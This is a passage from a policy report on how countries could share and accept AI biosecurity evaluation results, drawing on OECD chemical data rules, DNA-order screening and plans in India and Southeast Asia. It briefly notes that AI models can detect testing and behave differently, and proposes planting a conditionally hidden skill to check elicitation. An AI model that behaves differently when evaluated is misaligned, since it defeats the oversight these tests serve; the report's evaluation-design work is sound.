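| Adequate evidence | Valid and reproducible tests with strong elicitation | In California, what the framework promises; federal criteria are unpublished | Fixed pass marks for the model's answers | The institute's scientific judgement |
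| Who sees the file | The AI Office, with few redactions | The public sees summaries; federal testers see what the company offers | Regulators see the security assessment | The institute sees what the company offers |
| What can follow | Stronger safeguards, fines, restriction or recall | State penalties for breaking a framework; federal export controls | Changes to the service or suspension | Advice and voluntary changes |

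The next table shows how much of each part of the file could be reused. The ratings are judgements about each part's usefulness as evidence, not legal rulings.

| Part of the file | European Union | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and settings | Yes | Yes | Background only | Yes |
| Uplift study | Yes, with its uncertainty | Yes | Background only | Yes |
| Safeguard evaluation | Partly; other languages need tests | Yes | No; the provider must use its own Chinese question bank | Yes |
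| Restricted annex | Partly, subject to national security law | By agreement | Unlikely | By agreement, subject to export rules |
| The company's conclusion | Only with a safety margin | Under its California framework | No | For information |

The raw measurements are the easiest part of an evaluation to reuse in another country. A score of 62% under stated conditions is equally true everywhere, although countries use it to answer different questions. The conclusion is the hardest part to reuse because it also depends on one company's choice of threshold. A company that wants to reuse its file should therefore report the measurements separately from the conclusion, giving the 24 and 15 successes as well as the statement that the model was "below threshold."

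### What cannot easily cross a border

Export controls affect the annex most. American rules cover technology for developing or producing listed pathogens, and giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A testing team might therefore need a licence to show a transcript to one member but not to another. European rules also control such technology. The European and American lists are similar because the United States and the EU's members coordinate them through the Australia Group, an informal export-control arrangement that also includes Britain, Japan and India but not China.

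American and European rules both generally exempt published information, so the company can share scores and methods with everyone by publishing them. Publication is also the easiest way to make hazardous test items legal to share, but it is the least safe because anyone could then get them. Controlled sharing between trusted institutes may be the most sensible choice for these items, but it involves the most legal work.

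The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic shows that export controls can also apply to the model itself. If the United States barred the export of the weights, Britain's institute might have to test the model through the company's servers, and the AI Office's power to demand the weights would conflict with American law.

Classification can also keep important results from European regulators. Suppose an American agency tests the company's model with questions based on intelligence about real attackers, and the model does much better than on the ordinary benchmark. If that result were classified under American law, the company would have to leave it out of its European Model Report, and the AI Office would see only the lower, more reassuring score. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among possible methods, but someone with clearance would have to check that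 the proxy and the original gave similar results.

China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the EU's AI Office requested test data from a Chinese developer that sells in Europe, and China treated this as a law-enforcement request, the developer could have to either miss the European deadline or break Chinese law. China's state secrets rules could also prevent the developer from sharing some material.

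Trade secrets are easier to handle, because regulators can receive them without publishing them. California lets companies redact trade secrets from public documents, but companies must describe and justify the redaction as far as they can and keep the original for five years. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately. The Commission could therefore send the company's file to an institute abroad under such an agreement, but no country can assume it will receive a copy.

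Companies can shorten this process by giving the file to several governments themselves or by letting outside evaluators publish. Under the EU Code, a company may delay publication of outside testers' findings on a released model by no more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would increase the risk. Countries that have no agreement with the company or the Commission can then see the published score.

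### The weapons treaty, the Paris Call and the US–China talks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the closest thing to a shared law on the risk these evaluations measure. The United States, China, Britain and every EU member have joined it. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Article IV requires each country to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory, which could justify a national law on AI assistance in making them. Article X encourages countries to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes, which could include evaluation methods.

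The Biological Weapons Convention has no standards for testing AI and no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. Member countries make annual declarations about facilities such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, but the declarations do not cover AI models. A country could comply with every article without evaluating any model. A score of 62% also cannot show a breach, because a breach depends mainly on why someone makes or keeps a biological agent.

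The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 addresses the subject much more directly. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models, with attention to CBRN misuse. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools and red-team protocols. For the imagined file, they would publish the scores, settings and numbers of participants but withhold the annex.

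The declaration leaves the binding choices to each country. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and the applicable safety standards are those that national authorities set or recognise. The declaration sets no biological threshold and no deadline for the common framework. The word "verification" appears among the matters needing urgent results in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) but not in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and neither version specifies who would verify what.

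Support has grown since the first announcement. The Canadian page lists six governments and describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements, while the Dutch page lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. A standard format could still spread through the companies that signed, since they would have little reason to prepare a different public report for each country.

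The United States and China announced a separate dialogue on AI and a line of communication for incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. The two governments have announced no common biological tests, exchange of results or shared threshold. The incident line could help once something has gone wrong, but a file like the imagined one is an earlier warning, and neither country has publicly promised to send the other such warnings.

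## Test results that countries already accept from one another

The EU AI Act, the American state laws and the Paris Call do not require any government to accept another's AI test results. Chemical regulators have had to accept one another's test results since 1981. Checking a synthetic DNA order in one country also protects people in others. DNA makers have an international standard for these checks, but their governments are still writing separate rules.

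### One chemical test for many countries

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires governments in the system, known as MAD, to accept safety data from one another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. For example, if an Indian company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan, Canada and Brazil, all three governments will want to know whether long exposure harms animals. Without the agreement, the company might have to repeat the same rat study for each.

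The test guidelines are more than 160 agreed methods. They specify details such as how many animals to use, how to give the doses and what to measure, so that two laboratories can study the same effect in the same way. The OECD revises them almost every year. In October 2012, for example, it added two guidelines, updated seven, corrected one and deleted seven. Since 2018 a specialist committee has been able to approve changes without going to the OECD's governing Council, because the changes are purely technical.

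Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a "managerial quality control system" for planning, performing, monitoring, recording and reporting studies (OECD, 2015). One person, the study director, is responsible for the whole study and approves a written plan in advance. Staff record intended changes to the plan separately from accidental departures. People who take no part in the study check that the laboratory follows the GLP principles. The laboratory keeps the original records so that an inspector can trace a number in the report back to the day it was recorded. The rules grew partly out of a 1970s scandal in which American investigators found fabricated safety data at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory.

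The third part is inspection. A 1989 OECD act, summarised in Canadian government guidance, requires countries to monitor laboratories by visiting them and auditing individual studies. Countries have to accept another country's data only if that country has set up an authority to do this monitoring. Inspectors from other countries then evaluate the authority's work. According to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, governments must accept data from countries that have passed this evaluation, but do not have to accept data from others. An official in Tokyo therefore does not need to know anything about the Indian laboratory, as long as foreign inspectors have found India's inspectorate competent.

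Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the system since 1997. By 2021 seven had become full members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand (OECD, *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report*, 2021). China was not among them. A newcomer usually starts as a provisional member and accepts other countries' data while it builds its own inspectorate. The others have to accept its data only after it passes the evaluation. This gives it a strong reason to pass, but its laboratories face foreign competition before other countries have to accept their data.

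The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. It also spares many laboratory animals. The 1981 decision was also meant to make better use of scarce specialists and test facilities, a gain that is harder to value in money.

Governments accept the data but draw their own conclusions from it. Suppose the rat study finds no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. One country might divide this by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people, and set a limit of 0.1. Another country that accepts the same study might divide by a further 10 to protect children and set a limit of 0.01. Each country also decides which tests it requires, so it can ask the company for a study that the others do not require.

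GLP can show that a laboratory ran and recorded a study properly, but not that the study was the right one to run. In the dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, academic scientists complained that regulators relied on industry studies that followed GLP but used insensitive methods, and dismissed more sensitive university research that did not follow GLP. An AI evaluation could likewise be perfectly documented and still be uninformative.

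### Checks on DNA orders

Biologists often order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. This makes it harder to turn a design on a computer into a living organism, whether or not an AI system produced the design.

The main international standard is ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in March 2024. It covers the production and quality control of double-stranded DNA, according to its summary (ISO (2024)). Most of the text concerns matters such as purity and yield, and the biosafety and biosecurity requirements take up only about a page of the final draft (ISO (2023)). *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson (2025)) describes these requirements as an overview of the expected sequence and customer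 screening, with few details. The requirements also cover the security of the laboratory and its computers.

The standard does not include its own list of controlled sequences and relies on lists made by others. Governments have drawn up lists of dangerous organisms for different purposes, such as deciding who may keep a pathogen or what a company may export. The European and American export lists are similar, while China has its own, so a company that sells in several countries must track several sets of rules. A list of organisms also does not determine which sequences should be controlled, because many genes in a dangerous organism are harmless and also occur in its harmless relatives.

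The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent foundation, tries to align these practices. According to Peresson, it maps what suppliers do, holds international workshops and writes supplementary guidance for ISO 20688-2. It also promotes free screening software. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) introduces one such tool, the Common Mechanism, and lists the cost of developing screening tools among the barriers to adoption. Free software can spread a common practice among companies even without an agreement between their governments.

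In June 2026 ISO registered a proposal for a third part of the standard, which would give guidance on carrying out the biosecurity requirements. Its scope includes record-keeping, reporting and oversight, and extends to other kinds of synthetic DNA and RNA (ISO 2026). The new part would still create no legal duties or binding list.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must send orders to a NIST-verified screener, check their customers and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Its minimum sequence length is the same as the ISO standard's. NIST will set the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern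 and test the screeners. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the 2024 framework the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements.

Two bills in Congress would extend gene synthesis screening to the whole American market. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a Senate bill that adds audits and adversarial tests. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

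Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. The European Commission calls national screening rules "divergent or absent" in its proposal for a European Biotech Act. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on market access may spread screening abroad without multilateral diplomacy. A supplier in Singapore that wants to sell to a federally funded laboratory in Boston would have a commercial reason to meet NIST's standard. This is quicker than negotiating a treaty, but the United States alone decides what the standard requires. If the EU later introduced its own verification, the same supplier might have to pass both, which is the kind of duplication that the OECD's Mutual Acceptance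 of Data (MAD) system prevents for chemicals.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A chemical will be the same substance ten years after a laboratory tests it, but an AI developer can change a model's tools, instructions or safeguards overnight and keep the name. Countries would therefore have to accept results for a particular system configuration and agree on which changes require a new test. If a model's weights are public, two institutes can confirm that they tested the same weights by comparing checksums (short codes computed from the files). If the model runs on the developer's servers, outsiders need an inspector who can check the developer's records.

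A developer could run a short set of tests after each change and repeat the full evaluation only if the scores moved by more than an agreed amount. To choose that amount, governments would need to know how much scores vary when the model has not changed. AI models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that does not arise in toxicology.

Elicitation is a greater difficulty. Measurement scientists use a "reproducibility limit" to describe how far two laboratories' results can differ in the normal course of things. If s is the standard deviation of results between laboratories, the limit is

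R = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

and two laboratories should differ by more than R only about 5% of the time.

In the AAIMES Network's pilot, the three institutes' mathematics scores after Singapore's correction were 96.4%, 94.8% and 96.2%, which gives an s of about 0.9 and a limit of 2.4 points. On the reading test, where each institute chose its own prompts, the scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7, which gives an s of about 4.7 and a limit of 13 points. Three institutes are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between the two tests is large. With a limit of 13 points, a country whose threshold is 80 could safely rely on a foreign reading score of 60 but would learn little from a score of 75.

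Chemical regulators reduce differences in test results by fixing the method. A fixed prompt would also bring AI scores closer together, but the scores might all be too low, because an attacker can try other prompts. A guideline could specify two scores, one with fixed settings and one after a stated amount of effort to get the model's best performance. Other countries could accept the fixed-settings score fairly soon. They would have less reason to accept the best-effort score until institutes with different staff and budgets reached similar results.

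AI evaluation also differs from chemical testing because evaluators have to keep many biology questions private, while anyone can read the OECD's test guidelines. MAD offers a partial solution. The official in Tokyo does not need to see the Indian laboratory's original records, because an Indian inspector can audit them on site. Similarly, an inspector in the country where an AI evaluation took place could read the hazardous questions and the model's answers, and certify that the public report matches them. STREAM already allows an independent body to attest to secret details, and the chemical system adds a way to check whether that body is competent.

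An inspector could not solve contamination, so evaluators must keep replacing questions. Countries would then have to show that the new questions were as hard as the old ones. Item response theory can help, but only if evaluators try both sets on some of the same models or people. Each trial also exposes the questions to more readers.

Few countries have anyone who could carry out the inspections. Even the EU's AI Office has only a small evaluation unit, and most governments have no AI institute. The shortage matters less for countries that only want to use results than for those that want others to accept theirs. A small country could accept data from approved institutes abroad if it had a few people able to interpret a report, but it would depend on institutes that may be reluctant to find fault with their own country's most valuable companies.

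Testing can be independent without governments running every test. Chemical companies normally pay for the studies covered by the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which are done in their own laboratories or by contractors. Governments accept the results because inspectors can check the work. AI developers could similarly keep running most of their own evaluations if they opened their records to inspectors.

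### Benchmarks and human trials

MAD covers only non-clinical studies, and drug trials in people fall under other rules. AI evaluation has a similar division between benchmarks and uplift studies. Drug regulators sometimes accept a foreign trial but ask for a "bridging study", a smaller local trial that checks whether the result applies to their own population. AI evaluators could likewise accept a foreign study and run a smaller local one for the stages of a task where they expect local conditions to matter.

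The economic argument for mutual acceptance is also weaker for uplift studies. If ten countries each repeated the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, they would need 1,530 participants instead of 153. Most of that repetition would be waste for a well-established chemical test, but here it would make the result more precise. The original trial's ratio of 0.79 had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the ten trials together gave the same ratio, the interval would narrow by a factor of √10 on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.54 to 1.15. This would help rule out a large benefit from AI, as long as the effect was similar in each country.

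Countries should share uplift data without treating any single trial as conclusive. They could agree on a common design, have each country's institute run one part, and combine the results. This would still cost less than ten large national studies, and a mistake in one country would be easier to notice.

### What governments could copy now

An AI institute could already follow GLP's rules on organisation with very little new science. It could name one person responsible for each evaluation, write a plan in advance, record every change to prompts or settings, and keep all the transcripts. Staff who did not run the test could check the report against those records. These practices would have helped with the scoring error in the Network's pilot.

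The members of the AAIMES Network could also start to evaluate one another. Staff from Singapore might spend a week at the British institute, choose a finished evaluation and try to trace each published figure to a transcript. A second exercise could test how well the institutes do elicitation. Someone would train a model to show a harmless skill, such as solving an unusual kind of puzzle, only under certain conditions, and give every institute the same amount of time to find it. If an institute missed the skill, it would have a clear reason to improve, and the others would have a reason to be careful with its low scores.

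Governments could copy the American DNA policy's use of a public list of approved suppliers. They could test evaluation companies, publish the names of those that pass and buy evaluations only from them. This would give the companies a commercial reason to meet the standard, and countries where the government can already choose its contractors would not need a new AI law. Free tools like those IBBIS promotes would help evaluators in countries with small budgets.

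Countries should not be bound to accept one another's results until measurement improves. They could reasonably start with benchmarks that have fixed settings and automatic scoring, once several institutes have shown that their results agree. Tests of AI agents, best-effort scores and uplift studies need more work. Separate methods for biological AI models could come earlier in some cases, because their scores are easier to reproduce.

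The OECD also built its system in stages. Experts began work on GLP in 1978, the duty to accept data followed in 1981, the rules on inspecting laboratories came in 1989, and non-members could join from 1997. Governments cannot wait nineteen years for every part of an AI system of this kind to be ready. But they would be taking a larger risk than the OECD did if they left a similar eight-year gap between the duty to accept data and the rules on inspection, because AI tests are less settled.

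### Proposals for AI and the bodies that could run them

The EU AI Act contains a narrow form of mutual acceptance. Article 39 lets testing bodies from another country assess high-risk AI systems for the European market if that country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet equivalent requirements. The article does not cover the evaluations of general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises, so evaluations of biological risk would need a separate arrangement.

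*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal, in which an international organisation would certify countries' oversight of AI rather than individual companies. Countries could then restrict trade with those that lacked a certificate. MAD also relies on checking the national authority, but a country that fails the evaluation loses only the right to have its data accepted. Trade restrictions would give governments a stronger reason to comply, but they would also hurt countries that could not afford an AI institute.

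A general objection to mutual acceptance is that one mistake can spread to every country that accepts the result. Suppose an institute misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second institute tests the model independently and is equally fallible, both will miss the ability only 4% of the time. A country that relies on the first result alone gives up this protection. The second test helps less if both institutes use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. Governments could keep most of the savings from mutual acceptance by accepting routine results and repeating a small random sample, or by requiring a second test only for the most capable models.

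It is also unclear which organisation should run such a system. NTI compared seven existing bodies in *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* when it planned the forum.

| Body | What it does | Drawback that NTI identified |
|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Brings together technical and social experts, with a secretariat at the OECD | Does not develop standards or put its recommendations into practice |
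| Partnership on AI | Gives businesses research and guidance on AI | Had no standards, tools or government members |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations | Funds research with public and private money | Shapes markets rather than writing standards |
| World Institute for Nuclear Security | Supports people who work with nuclear materials | Does not set standards or support research |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Writes technical standards and carries out audits as a UN agency | Takes more than two years to develop a standard |
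| IBBIS | Develops biosecurity tools and works to strengthen standards | May have limited reach without official ties to the UN |
| World Economic Forum | Connects businesses and governments | Does not set standards or develop tools |

ICAO is the closest of the seven to the chemical system. It has 193 member countries, but its council includes elected states of "chief importance" in air transport. NTI suggests that a similar structure could balance broad representation with the experience of countries that develop the most AI. NTI also thinks a faster version of ICAO's two-year process might be possible. Two years would be too slow for a biology benchmark that models may saturate before countries approve it, but might suit rules on record-keeping and inspection, which change less often.

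For the longer term, NTI considered moving the Forum into a UN agency or another standard-setting body, keeping it independent, or making it part of an existing AI initiative. It thought agreement on a new UN body was unlikely and suggested that a growing "coalition of the willing" could make progress in the meantime. Such a coalition could admit newcomers on published conditions, as MAD does. A Chinese institute, for example, could begin as a provisional member and open its procedures to foreign inspectors, if China and the existing members agreed to the visits.

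## Adapting evaluation to India and Southeast Asia

India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand already belong to the system under which countries accept one another's chemical test data. Of the four, only Singapore has led joint tests of AI models. On 20 February 2026, a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi discussed how countries with uneven resources should oversee AI in biology. The transcript appears in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026).

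### The argument from uneven capacity

Suryesh, a biosecurity specialist on the panel who disclaimed any expertise in AI safety, made most of the case for local adaptation. It has five steps:

1. Controls on dangerous biology have traditionally been physical, such as inspections of laboratories and rules on moving materials. AI tools shift some of the risk to the design stage, before these controls apply.
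2. Indian research institutions vary widely in governance capacity, compliance culture and technical expertise.
3. Safety frameworks from well-resourced countries may therefore fit them badly and become "more performative than functional".
4. Occasional inspections and paper reviews are too slow to keep up with AI.
5. A single authority in Delhi cannot oversee everything, so institutions should share the work. They could add AI checks to grant reviews and set up panels trained in both AI and biosafety.

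Suryesh later qualified the first step, pointing out that nobody can modify a virus without physical infrastructure. Laboratory controls therefore still matter, and the biosafety officers who apply them are well placed to watch for new risks. Suryesh offered the third step as a suspicion and named no foreign framework that had failed in India.

The second and fifth steps are in tension. If institutions differ so much, spreading oversight among them leaves the weakest to check themselves. Suryesh's remedy was to train biosafety officers and let them report incidents to the national leadership. This could work where such officers exist, but someone else would have to oversee institutions without them.

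Another panellist, P.T., who had helped with RAND Europe's recommendations on biological tools, wanted an independent AI institute with formal ties to government, and a new risk assessment every six months. The two proposals are compatible, since a national institute could test models while local officers decide how their laboratories may use them.

### Uplift and the capacity to oversee it

Suryesh also wanted evaluators to consider uplift "relative to the government capacity" to oversee it. Uplift studies usually compare AI with conventional tools instead, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift by the same comparison.

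An uplift study could give the same result in two countries even if a comparison with government capacity would show a difference between them. Suppose AI design tools double the number of projects that need a biosafety review in each country, from 100 to 200 a year. If officers can review 250 projects a year in the first country but only 120 in the second, the first can still review everything, while the second has 80 projects that must wait or go ahead unchecked.

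The number of projects may well grow. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring in more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the margins of normal safety rules. Measuring review capacity makes most sense for these actors and for accidents. An attacker will not submit a project for review, so for deliberate misuse the relevant capacities are checking DNA orders, investigating suspects and detecting outbreaks.

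Capacity is also hard to measure, and a government may exaggerate its own. Evaluators should report uplift and capacity separately, so that other countries can reuse the uplift figure even if they distrust the capacity figure.

### Shared criteria for disease surveillance

The panel's call for shared evaluation criteria concerned a different use of AI, in which governments detect outbreaks, for example from patterns in symptoms or genetic sequences. P.T. said that Southeast Asian countries, even neighbours such as Singapore and Malaysia, build these systems on incompatible data standards and under different laws. Models trained on unrepresentative data work worst in places with poor data, which often need the most help.

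P.T. proposed compatible data standards, legal agreements on data sharing that countries negotiate before an emergency, and shared criteria that each country builds into its own surveillance system. Suppose two countries both require a system to detect 80% of outbreaks within a week, and each tests the same system on records of its last 20 outbreaks. The system detects 18 within a week in the country where hospitals report daily, but only 9 in the country where clinics report weekly. It meets the shared criterion only in the first country, so the second needs better data or another system.

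This works less well for misuse, because no country has records of 20 biological attacks to test a model on, and a proxy test with a shared pass mark may not measure the danger. It works better for safeguards, since countries could agree on an acceptable failure rate and each test against it in its own languages. P.T.'s advice to negotiate early also applies. Before anyone has a dangerous test result, governments could agree on who may see it.

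### What the region has built

India relies mainly on existing law. In the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a government-appointed committee concluded that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. It preferred voluntary measures, some of which could become mandatory later, and left enforcement to sector regulators. Its overview of risks includes malicious use, with deepfakes as the example, and threats to national security, but does not name biological misuse.

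The committee also wants an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". This suits fraud or discrimination, which produce many cases to study, but for biological weapons it could mean waiting for an attack. A better model is the committee's recommendation that the government review the law on prenatal testing because people could misuse AI to determine a foetus's sex from scans. The government could likewise review its biosafety rules before anyone has done harm.

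Accounts differ on whether India has a working AI safety institute. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, describes one that links universities, companies and public bodies through a "hub-and-spoke" model. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counts 13 AI safety projects with government support. But *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an October opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. Both accounts could be fair, because India could have a network of research projects without having a team that can test a new model at short notice.

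India is also mainly a user of other countries' models. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), company founder Chetan Mangalwedhe puts independent testing ahead of another set of principles. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wants a regulator that can delay unsafe releases. Access to the most advanced models may depend on diplomacy. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports negotiations over a model for testing the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, not for biology.

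Several of the other plans come from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025) proposes a national database under an independent ombudsman. Its definition of an incident includes harm to health and threats to national security, so a biological incident would count. It also defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so an AI system giving someone dangerous biological advice could qualify even if the person never used the advice.

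Geetha Raju told the panel that a safety commons for the Global South would be ready in a year or two. This appears to be the Trusted AI Commons, which CPPR's *India AI Summit* describes as an open, federated repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks and red-teaming frameworks. Because it is open, it could hold only harmless biology questions. Research ICT Africa (2026) notes that the summit's initiatives are voluntary.

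A separate Global South Network for Trustworthy AI started the same day. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists that network's first five projects, which cover multilingual tests, gender-related harms, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems.

| Initiative | Status | Does it cover biological misuse? |
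|---|---|---|
| India's AI guidelines | Voluntary, November 2025 | Not named in the overview of risks; national security could include it |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Hub-and-spoke network | Its general testing role could include it |
| Indian incident database | Proposal, October 2025 | Yes, but only once something has happened |
| Trusted AI Commons | Announced February 2026 | It could hold suitable tests |
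| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Launched February 2026 | Not among its first five projects |
| Guide by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Voluntary | No, according to NTI |
| Singapore's health and environment agencies | Operating | They watch for outbreaks, whatever the cause |

NTI's verdict on the ASEAN guide comes from its *Risky Business*, which examined 141 countries in the Global South. It found that 27% of them, or about 38, had national AI strategies and that none of these strategies addressed biosecurity. NTI published the count before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so it is a baseline rather than a description of 2026. Some newer documents would be hard to classify in an updated count. India's guidelines mention national security in general terms, and Sierra Leone has endorsed the Paris Call, which covers biological misuse but is not a national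 strategy. A new count should list such cases separately, because a reference to national security gives officials no instruction to test anything.

### What to test first

Money limits what these institutions can do. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the government's main AI programme has a budget of 1,000 crore (10 billion) rupees for 2026–27, after the government cut the previous year's from 2,000 crore to 800 crore. That is roughly £83 million, at about 120 rupees to the pound, for everything from computing to training. Britain has announced up to £300 million for a single AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). Business Standard's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), which gives the sums in euros, reports that much of this will be credits for using AI models rather than cash.

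*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies the European legal principle of proportionality in three steps to decide how much testing is enough. The lead authors work at the EU's AI Office, and the co-authors include researchers from RAND.

- Suitability. An evaluation must provide enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous.
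- Necessity. No other evaluation should be equally informative and less of a burden.
- Balance. The burden should not clearly outweigh the information gained.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests that are informative when a model fails them. In their cybersecurity example, testers tell the model which section of code contains a flaw. A model that still fails to find it is unlikely to find flaws in real attacks, while a model that succeeds needs a harder test. In biology, testers could first give a model all the facts about a harmless experiment that failed and ask what went wrong. A refusal would not count as failure.

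The principle protects developers from excessive demands, and a poor country's government can also apply it to its own spending. Suppose an institute has 40 models to test, of which 10 are capable enough to be a concern. A quick test costs 1 unit and a detailed one costs 20, so testing all 40 in detail would cost 800. If the quick test flags 95% of the capable models and 20% of the others, about 15.5 models go on to detailed testing. The total cost is then about 350, and the institute misses 0.5 of the 10 capable models on average.

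If the institute runs the quick test carelessly, so that only 70% of the capable models pass, the total falls to 300 but the institute misses three capable models. The worse programme looks more efficient because the institute has fewer models to investigate. An institute therefore needs to check its quick test on models already known to be capable before it counts the savings.

Quick tests are of little use for the leading models of 2026, since nearly all would pass. A small institute should take the results of these tests, and of expensive uplift studies, from the AI Security Institute, SecureBio or the developers. It can take ratings of biological AI models from the Global Risk Index, if RAND shares them. Its own tests should cover what others have missed, such as safeguards in local languages and models that local organisations have modified.

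Open-weight models need particular attention because local universities can run and change them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's recommended approaches, and most met none.

Countries that rely on evaluation results from elsewhere still need people who can interpret them. P.T. told the panel that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed expert virologists "by 94%". The actual finding was that o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts, which does not show how large its lead was.

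### A modest national programme

Imagine a Southeast Asian country with 30 biological research institutions that gives a small evaluation unit $500,000 a year.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Six staff: two biologists, two AI engineers, a statistician and a lawyer | $240,000 |
| Computing and access to models | $60,000 |
| Outside reviewers, including speakers of local languages | $60,000 |
| Training for biosafety officers | $60,000 |
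| An incident line and a yearly emergency exercise | $30,000 |
| A reserve for tests by foreign institutes or contractors | $50,000 |

The unit first asks the institutions which AI systems they use and finds 12. Six are foreign general-purpose models that run on the developers' servers. For these, the unit collects published results and checks that the tested version and settings match what local researchers use. Four are biological AI models, and the unit starts with outside ratings of them. The last two are open-weight language models that local universities have trained further. Nobody abroad has tested these versions, so the unit spends most of its testing budget on them.

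One university has adapted a model for research on crop diseases. The original model scored 55% in a foreign test of 200 harmless troubleshooting questions. The unit runs the same questions and gets 53% for the original and 56% for the adapted model. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so these scores don't show a real difference between the models. The unit's score for the original is also close to the foreign result, which suggests that the unit is running the test properly.

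The adapted model's safeguards, however, are weaker. It refuses only 40 of 100 requests that stand in for harmful ones, while the original model refuses 90. The foreign safeguard result therefore no longer applies, though the foreign capability result is still a reasonable guide. The unit has learned this without an expensive trial with human participants, and it asks the university to add a filter and limit access to registered staff.

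The unit also helps biosafety officers decide which projects to review. Local researchers start 120 projects a year that use AI design tools, and the officers can review 60. The unit classes 15 as high risk, 45 as medium and 60 as low, so the officers can review all the high- and medium-risk projects. If the number of projects in each group doubled, they could review all 30 high-risk projects but only 30 of the 90 medium-risk ones. The ministry could anticipate this shortfall and either train more officers or restrict some tools.

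Public purchasing could give the unit more influence than its budget suggests. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation helped found the Global South Network, sees procurement as a way for poorer countries to shape the market. The government could, for example, buy AI systems for public laboratories only from developers that give the unit their full test reports. Developers might do little in response to one small country, but several countries could make the same demand.

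All of this needs repeating as models and laboratories change. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (2026) likewise argues that safeguards in general need constant maintenance rather than a single approval. The programme would still have a large gap, because it could do little about an attacker who downloads a model and works outside any institution.

### When adaptation becomes an excuse

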